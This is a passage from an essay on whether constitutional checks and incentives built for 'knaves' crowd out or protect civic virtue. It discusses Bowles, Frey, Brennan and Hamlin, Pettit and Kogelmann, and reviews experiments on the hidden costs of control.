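Data from an experiment by the economists Irlenbusch and Ruchala can be used to estimate the two kinds of loss. They had 192 German students contribute to a common project, with no bonus, a low bonus or a high bonus for the largest contributor. Without a bonus, the students gave 37 units, while purely selfish players would have given 25. With the high bonus the students gave 53, while purely selfish players would have given 50 and separability predicts 62. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes calculate that the mere existence of a bonus removed 21 percent of the effect of the students' values, and that each further unit of bonus was 26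 percent less effective than separability predicts. Their calculation assumes a straight line through only two bonus levels, so the split between the two kinds of loss is rough, but the overall shortfall with the high bonus does not depend on that assumption.

The right response to crowding out is less obvious than critics of Hume sometimes suggest. If an incentive backfires, Bowles advises looking for another way to influence people. But if the incentive is only weakened, the right response may be to use more of it. Suppose a town has to raise vaccination by 6 units to stop an outbreak. Under separability, an incentive of 6 would be enough. In the mild case in the table, the town needs an incentive of 12, so crowding out doubles the incentive required and makes the policy more expensive.

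Counterproductive incentives may persist because they benefit the people who impose them. Bowles illustrates this with an experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which students played employers and workers. Incentives reduced the two sides' combined earnings. But under the contracts that economic theory recommends, employers made more than twice the profit they made by trusting workers, while workers earned less than half what they earned when trusted. An agency head may likewise have good private reasons to keep controls that save money but demoralise the staff.

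### What a control gives away

Economists have developed Bowles's informational explanation more fully than his others. In one model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, an employer knows more about a job than the worker does, so a worker who is offered a bonus may conclude that the job is unpleasant. Their later model, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes discuss, concerns what observers infer about the worker. When people are paid for good conduct, it no longer proves good character, so those who wanted to prove theirs have less reason to behave well.

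Sliwka (2007), in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs*, models what workers infer about other people from an employer's use of controls. Some workers are always selfish, some are always fair, and *conformists* are fair only if they believe that most of the people with fixed characters are fair. The employer knows the true proportions because she has seen many workers. The conformists don't know them, but they can see whether she chooses to trust or to control.

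A hypothetical minister has 200 tax clerks, 50 of whom are conformists. A clerk who acts fairly does 10 units of good work whether or not he is watched. A clerk who acts selfishly does 4 units if he is watched and none if he isn't. If the minister knew each clerk's character and could not affect it, she would lose nothing by watching them all.

Now suppose she knows that 70 percent of the other 150 clerks are fair. If she trusts everybody, the 45 selfish clerks stop working and she loses 180 units. But the conformists see that she is willing to take that risk, conclude that most clerks must be fair, and do 10 units each instead of 4. She gains 300 units from this, so she trusts everybody. If only 30 percent were fair, she would lose 420 units by trusting everybody, more than the 300 she could gain. She would then choose controls, and the conformists would correctly infer that most clerks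 are selfish and act selfishly too.

The result depends on the number of conformists. With only 20, even an optimistic minister would prefer controls, since too few clerks would respond to her trust. With 80, even a pessimistic minister would want to trust the clerks, so the conformists could no longer learn anything from her choice.

This is the most precise account available of how distrust could produce knaves, but it is awkward for critics of Hume because the controls do damage by revealing something true. The pessimistic minister has judged her clerks correctly and would do worse if she trusted them.

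The model also works only if controls depend on what the rule-maker believes. A founder who follows Hume writes the same checks whether he thinks officeholders are mostly honest or mostly corrupt. If everyone knows this, nobody can infer his opinion of officeholders from the checks. The signalling argument is therefore much stronger against controls that somebody chose to impose on a particular group, such as the cameras on one street, than against a separation of powers that has applied to everyone for two centuries.

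*Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?* (2013) supports the basic idea.

That paper reports an experiment in which some employers chose a contract knowing how other workers had behaved. Workers on a fixed wage put in nearly 50 percent more effort when an informed employer had chosen it than when an uninformed one had.

Sliwka himself describes a case in which controls strengthen the norm. Suppose conformists look only at their own colleagues, and selfish workers dislike controls enough to leave. If there are 30 fair workers and 70 selfish ones, controls that drove away more than 40 selfish workers and no fair ones would leave a fair majority for the conformists to follow. He also expects crowding out to be weaker where people can watch one another work, and stronger where the situation is new and nobody is sure how to behave. Laboratory experiments are new to their participants, so they may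 exaggerate the effect the same control would have in an established office.

### What would refute the position

A fine can improve conduct and still crowd out some civic virtue, so better conduct alone does not refute Bowles. But this defence could excuse almost any result unless researchers work out beforehand how much an incentive would improve conduct if, as separability assumes, it left virtue unchanged. If incentives then repeatedly had that full effect, even on people who had behaved generously without them, Bowles's general theory would be wrong.

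The separate explanations are easier to test. If information about the rule-maker matters, people should react worse to a control somebody chose to impose than to the same control assigned at random. If self-determination matters, even a timetable with no money attached should do harm. Frey's version predicts that people who voted for a control will resent it less than those who had no say, and that politicians under heavy checks will become less public-spirited than similar politicians under light ones.

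This evidence is not enough to show that distrustful rules *produce* knaves. A critic also has to show that people stay selfish after a rule is repealed, and that they break rules for gain as well as volunteering less. Even that would not settle whether the rule was a mistake. Bowles concedes that his historical cases show crowding out but not that it left people worse off. In medieval Genoa, formal enforcement of contracts displaced an older system of collective discipline among traders, and he thinks the city surely gained from the change.

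## The case for economizing on virtue without presuming its absence

As the Genoese case suggests, a society can benefit from needing less virtue, and a founder can seek that benefit without assuming that virtue is absent. Geoffrey Brennan adopted this position after writing *The Reason of Rules* with Buchanan, and developed it with the economist Alan Hamlin. In *Economising on virtue*, Brennan and Hamlin (2000) describe institutions that do not rely on people's virtue, so that other motives, including self-interest, support good results alongside it. The knave principle, by contrast, treats self-interest as the only support. Brennan and Hamlin trace the idea of economizing on virtue back at least to St Augustine, who treated private property as a guard against sin.

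### Robertson's scarce resource

The phrase goes back to a joke by the British economist Dennis Robertson. In a 1954 lecture at Columbia University, he asked what the economist economizes and answered "love", a word he took from the Duchess in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2020) reprints the passage, in which Robertson hopes that economists can contribute to the "full and thrifty utilization" of love, which he calls a scarce resource and the most precious thing in the world. Kirzner (1976), in *Kirzner on the Economic Point of View*, quotes the wording as "full but thrifty", which makes the tension between the two adjectives clearer.

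Robertson also compared the economist to a dog that should bark at policies that unnecessarily increase the strain between self-interest and public duty, and wag its tail at policies that keep the strain tolerable. Buchanan gave a different version in a 1977 paper, quoted by the blogger DBx in *Quotation of the Day* (2018). In Buchanan's version, Robertson tells economists to "minimize the use" of love and to bark at any proposal that needs love to work.

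The two versions differ on cases such as a lifeboat service with volunteer crews, which depends heavily on public spirit. An economist following Buchanan would object to it, while one following Robertson would object only if the town could get equally good crews some easier way. Robertson wanted love used fully, and a town that never called on its volunteers would waste some of it.

Both versions also treat love as a supply that use depletes, which may be wrong. Someone who often does unpaid work for her neighbours may tire of it, but she may also get into the habit and find it easier. If virtue grows with practice, an institution that spares people from using it conserves none of it, and may leave them with less in an emergency.

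### Three meanings of "economizing"

In *Democratic Devices and Desires*, Brennan and Hamlin distinguish economizing on virtue in use from economizing on it in allocation. A town's relief fund could economize in use by requiring two signatures on every cheque, so that it needs less honesty from each clerk. It could economize in allocation by keeping a single signature and giving the hardship grants, which are hard to check, to the clerk everyone trusts most. It would then need as much honesty as before but would use it where it does the most good.

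A third aim is to help virtue grow. In *Political mechanisms*, another chapter of the book, Brennan and Hamlin want a constitution to limit power, select the most virtuous people for office, and maintain an environment in which citizens take part in politics in the right spirit. They argue that orthodox economics is useful only for limiting power, because it has no category for virtue and so cannot be used to study who has more of it or what makes it increase.

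Selecting for virtue might itself encourage virtue. Brennan, in *Politics, Selection and the Public Interest*, argues that selecting people for their concern with the public interest gives people an incentive to develop that disposition. If the town always gives its most interesting posts to trustworthy clerks, a young clerk has a reason to become trustworthy. But a clerk who cultivates honesty to win promotion may drop it once she has been promoted.

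These aims can conflict. Requiring a second signature makes the fund less dependent on the clerks' honesty, but it may also make them think the town doubts them, and so make them less honest. In the abstract of their 1995 article *Economizing on virtue*, Brennan and Hamlin describe as widely held the idea that relying on virtue-saving institutions may undermine virtue. They describe a simple model of how one such institution relates to the emergence of virtue, but the abstract does not give the result. The book returns to the question with institutions that both sanction and screen, and with people who can choose their dispositions.

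### A court that nobody needs to use

In his paper on trust and adjudication, Brennan worked through a case in which two strangers can make a deal. If the first player refuses to trust the second, both get nothing. If she trusts him and he keeps his promise, each gets 2. If she trusts him and he cheats, he gets 3 and she loses 1.

Suppose 60 percent of people are trustworthy, and everybody knows this. A first player who trusts expects a payoff of (0.6 × 2) − (0.4 × 1) = 0.8, so she takes the risk. But a partner who cheats gets 3, while an honest one gets only 2. Brennan assumes that the more successful type gradually becomes more common, so the trustworthy share falls. Once it drops below a third, first players expect to lose by trusting, so they stop.

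He then adds a court. He draws its judges at random from the same population, so they are no better than anyone else, and only a player can bring a case. An honest judge gives a victim the 2 she was promised and leaves the cheat with nothing. A dishonest judge decides at random and also takes money from both sides. If the judge takes 3.5 from each, the victim ends up with −3 on average and the cheat with −2.

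With 60 percent of judges honest, a victim who goes to court expects (0.6 × 2) − (0.4 × 3) = 0, which is better than accepting her loss of 1, so she will sue. The cheat can foresee this. He expects (0.6 × 0) − (0.4 × 2) = −0.8 from cheating, against 2 from keeping his promise, so he keeps it. Since even dishonest people now behave honestly, no cases reach the court, cheats no longer earn more, and the trustworthy share stops falling.

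The threat works only if enough judges are honest. If a dishonest judge takes X from the victim, she will sue only when the trustworthy share P satisfies

P > (2X − 3)/(2X + 3).

The threshold is 40 percent for X = 3.5 and 70 percent for X = 8.5. Brennan adds a court of appeal to keep X down, since a judge who takes too much will provoke an appeal and lose what he took. The model economizes on virtue without presuming its absence, because traders don't need any, but the court would be useless in a nation made up entirely of knaves.

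This is a good counterexample to the claim that institutions that economize on virtue must erode it. But it does not answer Frey, because nobody in the model resents the court or draws conclusions from its existence. People change only by becoming more like whoever earns most. The court also only stops trustworthiness from falling and does not raise it. Brennan admits that he assumes an honest trader would make an honest judge, although judges face larger temptations, and that he does not explain who would stop judges from taking up cases uninvited.

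### Choosing people instead of correcting them

Brennan deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that nobody can tell honest people from dishonest ones in advance. If a founder can tell them apart even roughly, he can try to influence who holds an office instead of arranging rewards and penalties for whoever holds it.

The knave principle treats every candidate as a knave, which rules out improving the average character of officials by choosing among candidates. Public choice theorists reached a similar position by objecting to economists who treated politicians as benevolent. They insisted that politicians were no better or worse than other people, which was a reasonable correction. But as Brennan points out, this implies either that people do not differ in character or that no procedure can pick out the better ones. He finds the first deeply implausible, given the results of laboratory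 games, and he calls the method he had defended with Buchanan "unduly restrictive".

*Selection and the Currency of Reward* (1996) challenges economists' habit of explaining a market by the prices that lead producers to serve their customers, and an election by the competition that leads candidates to serve their constituents. An election can also be a way of finding people with a strong sense of public duty. On this view, civic virtue is an asset that some people have more of than others, and it is most valuable in jobs with delegated power.

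A small example shows what a founder gives up by ignoring these differences. A hundred people apply for ten posts, of whom 60 are willing and 40 are knaves. A willing official does 10 units of good work and a knave does none. A constraint would add 5 units to each knave's work and take 4 from each willing official's. The founder could also use a screen, such as a careful check of references, that passes 80 percent of the willing applicants and 30 percent of the knaves. He would then draw the ten officials by lot from the remaining 48 willing people and 12 knaves.

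| How the founder chooses | Willing officials (average) | Knaves (average) | Good work without the constraint | Good work with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By lot from all 100 | 6 | 4 | 60 | 56 |
| By lot from the 60 who pass | 8 | 2 | 80 | 58 |

The screen adds 20 units and the constraint loses 4, but a founder who assumed that all the applicants were knaves would expect the screen to add nothing and the constraint to add 50. The constraint does more damage after screening because it then falls on more willing people and fewer knaves, so someone who has already chosen officials well should be slower to impose controls on them.

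The screen's usefulness depends on how much damage a single knave can do. It is very effective in an assembly that decides by majority, where it raises the chance that willing people hold at least six of the ten seats from 64 percent to 98 percent. But if each official has a key to the treasury, even one knave may be too many, and the screen lowers the chance of having at least one only from over 99 percent to 91 percent. The treasury therefore needs safeguards against dishonest officials as well as a screen, which would have to stop 37 of the 40 knaves while still passing the 48 willing people to make ten honest keyholders more likely than not.

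Hume's emphasis was nearly the opposite, because he was writing about an assembly. He would probably not have found the 98 percent reassuring, since a reference check is weak evidence of how someone will act once his party starts to applaud him.

### Elections as a screen

Voters do most of the screening in a democracy. Braendle and Stutzer (2017) describe elections in this role as a chance to choose competent people who credibly represent the voters' interests. They add that if voters can to some extent tell good candidates from bad ones, choosing the good ones also disciplines the bad.

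Brennan and Hamlin base their optimism on the moral and expressive motives they attribute to voters in *Voting and elections*. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gives up practically nothing by supporting the candidate she thinks is more honest. If many voters do this, the winners should on average be more virtuous than the people who elected them. But because her vote is so unlikely to change the result, a voter also has little reason to find out whether a candidate is honest or just talks about honesty well.

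They also suggest that representatives might be paid less than comparable people in closely monitored private jobs, to attract the right sort of person. Field studies of pay and recruitment can test whether lower pay has that effect. In principle, low pay could also attract the wrong sort, since a candidate who plans to live on bribes would not be deterred by a small salary.

Brennan and Hamlin still recommend familiar checks such as divided powers, two legislative chambers and regular elections, because even officials chosen for their good character may lose good habits that nobody rewards or notices. Their argument differs from Brennan's work with Buchanan mainly in the reason it gives for the checks. A founder who accepts the new reason should also ask how each check affects the people he took care to select.

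### Pettit's order of precautions

The philosopher Philip Pettit, Brennan's colleague at the Australian National University, turned a similar idea into advice about which precautions to try first. In his chapter *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996), he argues that rational choice theory, read sympathetically, leads to subtler advice than its critics expect. Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design*, describes Pettit's scheme and later work that builds on it.

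Pettit contrasts two strategies. A *deviant-centred* strategy starts from the most shameless person who might hold a post, finds a reward or penalty strong enough to make him comply, and applies it to everyone. A *complier-centred* strategy starts from ordinary people, who are generally willing to comply but can be corrupted, and deals with the shameless separately.

His objections to the deviant-centred strategy overlap with those of Bowles, but he pays more attention to the options people notice. Someone browsing in a public library does not normally consider stealing a book, but a large notice about penalties may make her think of it. Likewise, an employee who faces heavy penalties for lateness must keep track of the time, and he will learn when nobody is checking whether he is late.

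A harsh sanction can also worsen the pool of applicants, because severe penalties may put off virtuous applicants while very high rewards attract knaves. If the constraint in the example led half the willing applicants to withdraw, 30 willing people and 40 knaves would remain, and a draw by lot would give the founder about four willing officials instead of six. This loss would be in addition to any damage to the motives of those who stayed.

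Pettit therefore wants designers to look for screens before they consider sanctions. A screen can exclude people, as when the parties to a lawsuit reject a juror who has an interest in the outcome. Rejecting the juror does not imply dishonesty, since even an honest person may find it hard to ignore such an interest. A screen can also change the options people have. A complaints procedure gives citizens a new way to act against a bad official, and a right to call expert witnesses gives a parliament choices it might not have thought of.

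The next step is to choose sanctions that willing people will not find insulting, and Pettit's favourite is the good opinion of others. *Liberalism and Republicanism* (Pettit, 1993) explains how this works in a jury. The judge tells the jurors that they must be conscientious, and vetting and secrecy are meant to ensure that they gain nothing by failing to be. They also have to discuss the case with one another, so a careless or biased juror risks looking foolish. These conditions might lead even a selfish juror to take some trouble, while giving a conscientious one no reason to feel accused.

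Pettit counts the selfish juror's effort as civic virtue because, on his reading of the republican tradition, civic virtue means reliably serving the public good, for whatever reason. This standard is much weaker than one that requires a willingness to serve without reward or pressure. It makes virtue easier to produce, but it could also hide crowding out, since jurors who are conscientious and jurors who only fear embarrassment would both meet it.

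He also recognises that esteem can fail. In a deeply divided society, jurors may care only what members of their own group think of them, as Hume's party man did.

For people who still misbehave, Pettit borrows a scale of sanctions that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed for the regulation of business. In their *enforcement pyramid*, a regulator begins at the base with persuasion and moves up a level only when the level below has failed. The top level is something like the loss of a licence. If the firm starts to comply, the regulator rewards it, even if its record is bad. Most firms never face the upper levels, but persuasion works partly because everyone knows those levels exist.

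The scale has an advantage over a single severe penalty, even apart from how people feel about being regulated. A regulator whose only weapon is closing a factory will hesitate to use it over a minor leak, so minor leaks go unpunished. Ayres and Braithwaite's approach also helps with people who comply only if others do. They can see that the regulator punishes persistent cheats without treating everyone as a cheat from the start.

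Under Pettit's scheme, the choice between trust and constraint depends partly on timing. In the example, a regulator who could limit the constraint to officials she had caught misbehaving would gain 5 units from each knave she caught and lose nothing from anybody else. If she caught both knaves, the total would be 90, compared with 58 when the constraint applied to everyone.

### Where screens and escalation fail

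As Brennan notes, selfish people want powerful posts for the same reason that the public wants to keep them out, so they will pretend to be public-spirited to get through a screen. If the knaves in the example learned to pass as often as willing applicants, the founder would be back to six willing officials and four knaves. If they prepared harder and passed more often than willing applicants, he would do better to choose by lottery. The screens that are hardest to game probably rely on facts a candidate cannot easily fake, such as a financial interest in a case or a long record of conduct. But a financial interest shows that a candidate faces temptation without revealing his character, and a record helps only with people who have already held some responsibility.

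Screening also depends on who does it. A governing party could define virtue as loyalty and screen out its opponents, as Tena-Sánchez says a totalitarian regime might. He makes the same complaint about enforcement pyramids, which could also secure obedience from the staff of a prison for dissidents. Both are tools for obtaining compliance, so anyone who uses them needs a separate argument that the rules deserve it. Brennan's random choice of judges avoids a corrupt selector but gives up the benefits of selection.

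Screens are also not obviously less insulting than sanctions. Some screens, such as excluding a juror whose brother is on trial, offend nobody. But a questionnaire about an applicant's honesty might offend her as much as an audit would, and unlike an audit, it comes before she has done any work.

Pettit does not give a clear example of how an institution should escalate from gentle measures to severe ones. Tena-Sánchez finds Pettit's proposals too vague to recommend particular policies, and so loose that a reader can often classify the same law as centred on deviants or on compliers. He considers the enforcement pyramid much more definite. Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky added practical details, including random inspections that trigger the next level and a rule that makes each step as automatic as possible, so that powerful firms cannot lobby their way out. A firm can also infer less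 about the regulator's opinion of it from an automatic step, which should make the step less insulting.

A regulator can respond to a firm's conduct only if she inspects the firm often enough to observe it. If she oversees thousands of small businesses and inspects each one once in several years, she may never get beyond the first level. Gunningham and Grabosky accept that a stricter first response may be justified in such cases. Tena-Sánchez describes the field evidence on these strategies as generally inconclusive, so their advantage over ordinary deterrence remains uncertain even where regulators can use them properly.

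The scheme is least suitable where a first offence cannot be undone. Braithwaite accepts, for example, that a police marksman should shoot a hijacker who has begun to kill hostages, if he can do so without endangering the others. Similarly, a treasurer who empties the public account and leaves the country is gone before anyone can apply the second level of the pyramid. An office like his needs strict controls from the first day, before the founder knows whether he has appointed a knave.

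## The case that constraints protect virtue

A treasurer who works under strict controls from his first day may come to resent them, as Frey would expect, but he may also get used to handling public money honestly. The philosopher Brian Kogelmann builds on this second possibility in his 2023 article *In Defense of Knavish Constitutions*. He calls a constitution knavish if it has checks such as two legislative chambers, an executive veto, limited powers and judicial review. He claims that political activity makes people knaves under any constitution and that, contrary to what critics say, a constitution with these checks cultivates virtue better than one without them.

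### Politics makes knaves anyway

Kogelmann argues that the mechanisms Frey and Bowles describe are present in ordinary politics. In Wendt's summary of the argument in *The Conduct of Politics* (2026), politicians always face outside control because they must win elections and satisfy their parties. They regularly learn from rivals, journalists and opinion polls that people distrust them. Lobbyists appeal to their self-interest, and so do colleagues who want to trade votes. A founder who left out the veto and the second chamber would remove none of these pressures. Bernard Williams made the related point in *Politics and moral character* that bribery is a working part of some political systems, but trying to stay in office is a political activity everywhere.

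How much this helps Hume's side depends on whether crowding out is categorical or marginal. If it is categorical, a politician's first election campaign has already done all the damage, and a veto adds none. If it is marginal, the veto does further harm, which the earlier harm from elections doesn't excuse. Kogelmann needs the loss to be mostly categorical, and the observation that politics is full of pressure doesn't establish that.

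The claim also applies to fewer people than the knave principle does. Tax clerks and judges with life tenure do not campaign, and lobbyists mostly leave the clerks alone. For them, a rule based on distrust could be the first sign that anyone doubts them.

The philosopher Lisa Herzog worries, much as Sliwka does, that people who keep hearing appeals to self-interest will conclude that everyone else is selfish and hold back too. Wendt answers on Kogelmann's behalf that ambition is so obvious in politics that people learn nothing new about it from a constitution for knaves.

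Power can also damage people in a way that has little to do with private gain. The political theorist Mark Philp, whom Wendt discusses, thinks leaders tend to develop hubris because they grow distant from other people and hear little criticism. They then abuse power for ends they believe are good, as in Philp's example of Watergate. Wendt expects the distortion to grow with the amount of power, in line with Lord Acton's dictum, so a check could protect a leader's judgment just by reducing his power. But Philp also thinks hubris can come from the disappointment of leaders who struggled for years to reach office and then find their power restricted, which suggests that checks could make hubris worse.

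### Virtue as practice

Kogelmann's second claim relies on Aristotle, who wrote that "we become just by doing just acts". On this view, nobody starts out virtuous. A beginner follows a rule because somebody makes her. With practice she comes to see its point, and eventually she can act well in cases the rule doesn't cover.

Kogelmann gives three examples of how checks give legislators practice in civic virtue. If a bill has to pass two chambers and survive a veto, its sponsors must compromise, and they may get into the habit of looking for terms others can accept. If a constitution lists and limits the legislature's powers, members get used to leaving some things alone. If courts can strike down unconstitutional laws, members have to think about the constitution when they draft bills, and they may come to respect it.

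Legal scholars have made similar proposals. Chad Squitieri of Catholic University, in *Treating Humans as Such*, gives the example of soldiers who stand their ground because the law punishes desertion, and who might in time become brave instead of only acting brave. He wants American courts to stop Congress from handing difficult policy questions to administrators, because a legislator who never takes a clear position never practises courage. Rozenshtein (2024) wants courts and Congress to encourage what he calls the executive virtues in presidents. Unlike Hume, he thinks that those who apply the constitution should consider a president's character, so that they can empower good presidents and constrain bad ones. The knave principle prescribes the same checks for both.

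Some supporters of institutional checks do not accept this theory. A Law & Liberty essay on the American framers warns that talk of fostering virtue obscures the limits of political institutions.

Kogelmann's claim is comparative, setting the usual checks on legislators against alternatives from Frey and Pettit. He reads Frey as replacing those checks with referendums and popular initiatives, which leaves legislators wide discretion between votes. Pettit would use gentle measures first and severe ones only if those fail, which also leaves wide discretion. A legislator with that much freedom gets little practice at restraint and is still exposed to the ordinary pressures of politics.

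This is a reasonable criticism of Pettit, whose scheme is vague about how an institution should escalate, but it is somewhat unfair to Frey. Legislators who know that voters can overturn a law have a reason to consult opponents before passing it, and doing so gives them similar practice in compromise. Frey also wants federalism, and his model country, Switzerland, has two legislative chambers.

### Protection from exploiters

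A check can also help people who already want to act well, without teaching them anything. Wendt notes that when well-meaning politicians know there are safeguards against knaves, they can be confident their efforts won't be wasted, so they have less reason to act like knaves themselves.

In an invented legislature of 100 members, each member can claim public money for a pet project. Forty are knaves who claim whenever they can. The other 60 would rather hold back. Twenty of them never claim, 20 start claiming once more than 35 colleagues are getting money, and 20 start once more than 50 are. With no check, the 40 knaves get their money, which leads the first 20 to join them. That brings the total to 60, which leads the next 20 to join, and in the end 80 members take money.

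If a second chamber blocks half of all claims, only 20 of the knaves succeed. That is too few to prompt anyone else to make a claim, so the total is 20 instead of 80. The check blocks 20 claims directly and prevents another 40 from people who were willing to hold back as long as others did. In the test of gains and losses, L is negative here.

The sociologist John Braithwaite, who helped develop the enforcement pyramid, has applied similar reasoning to whole societies. He starts his chapter *Institutionalizing Distrust, Enculturating Trust* by observing that distrust sours personal relations and workplaces. But the more trust there is, the more likely somebody is to breach it. His solution is to build distrust deeply into institutions, so that people can safely trust one another as much as possible in daily life. For example, a shopper who knows that an inspector tests the butcher's scales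 does not have to watch the butcher.

Sztompka (1997), in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, argues that democracies build trust partly by institutionalizing distrust of people in power. In his theory, how much people trust others depends on how trustworthy the others seem, on a basic trustfulness that comes from upbringing, and on their society's culture of trust, which he thinks governments can influence most easily. Democracy contributes to that culture through clear norms, openness, stability and accountability, and institutionalized distrust provides much of this. He also sees a paradox in how such distrust works, because it helps the culture of trust most when people treat it as insurance and use it sparingly, only after serious breaches.

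That condition does not fit easily with Kogelmann's theory. Impeachment can work as insurance that a country may not need for decades, but members learn compromise from a second chamber only if they have to bargain with it repeatedly. So the checks that give the most practice are not the ones Sztompka's argument supports best, and a founder who wanted both benefits would need both kinds of check.

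The distrust may not stay inside the institutions either. Ahrens, writing about the *Federalist*, points to two-party politics as a case where it spreads to relations between citizens. Supporters of the governing party are content to see it in control, while supporters of the other party have reason to be suspicious. If they extend that suspicion to neighbours who voted for the governing party, checks between politicians have done the opposite of what Braithwaite hoped.

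Trust is also different from virtue. The shopper trusts the butcher because of the inspector, but the butcher may be a knave who behaves well only because he expects an inspection. Braithwaite and Sztompka give reasons to think that checks let people rely on one another. That reliance is valuable in itself, but a society could have plenty of it and still have little willingness to behave well when nobody is checking.

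### Compliance and character

Kogelmann's examples have the same gap between compliance and virtue. When a veto forces a legislator to compromise, nobody can yet tell whether her character has changed. Aristotle himself recognized this difficulty, since he held that a just person must know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a settled character. Someone can perform just acts for years without meeting those conditions.

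A legislator can learn brinkmanship as well as compromise from bargaining with a second chamber. Under judicial review, she can also learn to vote for a popular bill she believes is unconstitutional and leave the judges to strike it down. This is very close to the cowardice Squitieri complains of when Congress leaves hard choices to administrators.

How people behave while the check is in place does not show which habit they have acquired. Suppose the country abolishes the invented legislature's second chamber after ten years. The table lists three possible effects of those ten years on the members.

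| Effect of ten years under the check | Members taking money under the check | Members taking money after repeal |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from protecting the willing | 20 | 80 |
| Habit: both impatient groups now put up with as many as 60 claimants | 20 | 40 |
| Resentment: ten of the members who never claimed become knaves | 25 | 90 |

Kogelmann's and Frey's theories differ very little in the middle column, but after repeal they differ by 50 members.

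Even good conduct after repeal would leave some doubt about whether members had formed a habit. They might hold back because they still expect their colleagues to, or because they think the second chamber could return. The evidence would be more convincing if they showed the same restraint among people they did not know, in a setting that never had the check. Timing would also help distinguish habit from protection against exploiters, because protection should improve conduct almost as soon as a check begins, while a habit should take time to form and be stronger in members who have served longer.

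Real legislatures occasionally change in ways that allow a useful comparison. Nebraska replaced its two chambers with one in 1937, so a historian could compare members who had served under the old system with newcomers and see who compromised more readily. The comparison would be imperfect because voters might have kept re-electing members who were already good at compromise. Laboratory experiments on habits of cooperation avoid that problem because the experimenter decides which rules each participant gets.

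### What Frey and Bowles could say

Frey and Bowles could agree that people acquire virtue through practice but deny that forced practice builds it. If external reasons displace internal ones, as Frey expects, a legislator who makes a hundred bargains because the constitution requires them may conclude that she bargains only when she has to, in which case she would have practised compliance rather than virtue.

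Aristotelians have long faced a version of this objection, since drilling people in habits seems at odds with teaching them to choose well. A common reply is that virtue is more like a skill than a routine, and that a learner needs room to use her judgment. But this reply supports much of Frey's argument, because a rule that leaves nothing to decide can't develop judgment. Dold and Petersen (2021), in *Stability of the liberal order, moral learning, and constitutional choice*, describe virtue as including the capacity to stand back from one's own preferences and ask what general rules require. They criticise Buchanan for not adequately explaining how people learn this, and draw on empirical research to argue that citizens take more responsibility for their constitution when lawmakers treat them as moral subjects and let them participate.

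Some checks leave more room to practise virtue than others. A second chamber makes a legislator reach agreement with someone but lets her negotiate the terms, while a formula that fixes every line of the budget gives her no such practice. Bowles could accept the second chamber without giving up his theory. He too cites Aristotle on good constitutions and good habits, but he disagrees with Kogelmann about which rules form those habits. Wendt considers the worry about crowding out overblown, but he also thinks that constitutions that guard against knaves somewhat less strictly than they could might still build good habits while leaving politicians more discretion. He adds that much of political virtue lies in judgments that no constitutional rule can reward.

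Sam Schmitt takes the critics' side more firmly in *The problem of low expectations and the principled politician* (2022). He argues that Buchanan's rules, which expect little of politicians, degrade their character and lead to constitutional decay. In Schmitt's view, Buchanan has no theory of what a politician should do when protecting a good rule doesn't serve her interest. This is a serious problem for a constitution full of checks, because politicians can usually amend it. A majority with enough votes to abolish judicial review no longer has to respect the courts. Whether it leaves them alone depends on the respect that Kogelmann expects politicians to have learned from years of judicial review.

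## Experiments on fines, controls and voluntary effort

It is rarely clear from history whether years of judicial review teach politicians to respect the courts or to resent them. Experimenters can test a simpler version of the question, though their subjects are students, parents and villagers and the stakes are small. They give people a chance to be generous or considerate, add a constraint for some of them, and measure how behavior changes.

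### A minimum for generosity

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, used a two-player game. The agent starts with 120 units of money and the principal starts with none. The agent can transfer any amount to the principal, and the experimenters double it. Before the agent decides, the principal can either leave her free or impose a minimum transfer of 5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the group. Each agent said in advance what she would send in either case.

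A knave sends nothing when he is free to choose and exactly the minimum when one is imposed, so G, the gain per knave, equals the minimum. If separability holds, an agent who would freely send 30 should still send 30 under a minimum of 10, because the minimum rules out nothing she wanted to do. If she sends less, the minimum has crowded out some of her generosity.

The loss per willing agent, L, has to be estimated. The last column of the table assumes that 30 percent of the agents were knaves, the top of the range Fehr and Gächter give for self-interested players.

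| Minimum | Average sent when free | Average sent under the minimum | Change | G | L (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | −12.9 | 5 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | −5.5 | 10 | 12.1 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 | +8.0 | 20 | −2.9 |

The weakest constraint did the most harm. A principal who imposed a minimum of 5 gained 5 units from each knave but lost about 21 from each willing agent, and his average income fell by half. Categorical crowding out would produce this pattern. L is negative in the bottom row because the minimum of 20 forced everyone who would freely have sent 10 or 15 to send more. Any resentment among them could not show, so the negative L is not evidence that agents welcomed the minimum.

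Most agents transferred less when the principal imposed a minimum. When Falk and Kosfeld asked about their feelings, most of those who had reacted badly described the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose, which are two of Bowles's mechanisms. Most principals who could impose a minimum of 5 or 10 chose not to, so those who did stood out.

These are large losses, and later researchers had trouble reproducing them. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) ran the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four more times, with a total of 476 students. They largely confirmed that some agents send less when controlled, but the losses were usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of control. If 30 percent of agents are knaves, a minimum of 10 breaks even when L is 4.3, about a third of the estimate from the original data, and a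 minimum of 5 breaks even when L is 2.1. The true losses may well be closer to these figures than to those in the table, though four repetitions averaging about 60 agents each could easily miss a moderate loss.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their subjects the questionnaire from the original study, which asked how motivated they would be in various imaginary jobs. The answers did resemble the original ones, which puzzled the researchers because the same people had reacted much less strongly in the game. So they ran the game with another 228 subjects, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. This time the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed the benefits.

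A likely reason is that an agent on a flat fee can promise a trusting principal 60 units at no cost to herself, which leaves her a lot to withdraw from a principal who controls her. With real money at stake, she would have promised less to begin with. If this is right, studies that ask people how they would react to a control will tend to overstate L.

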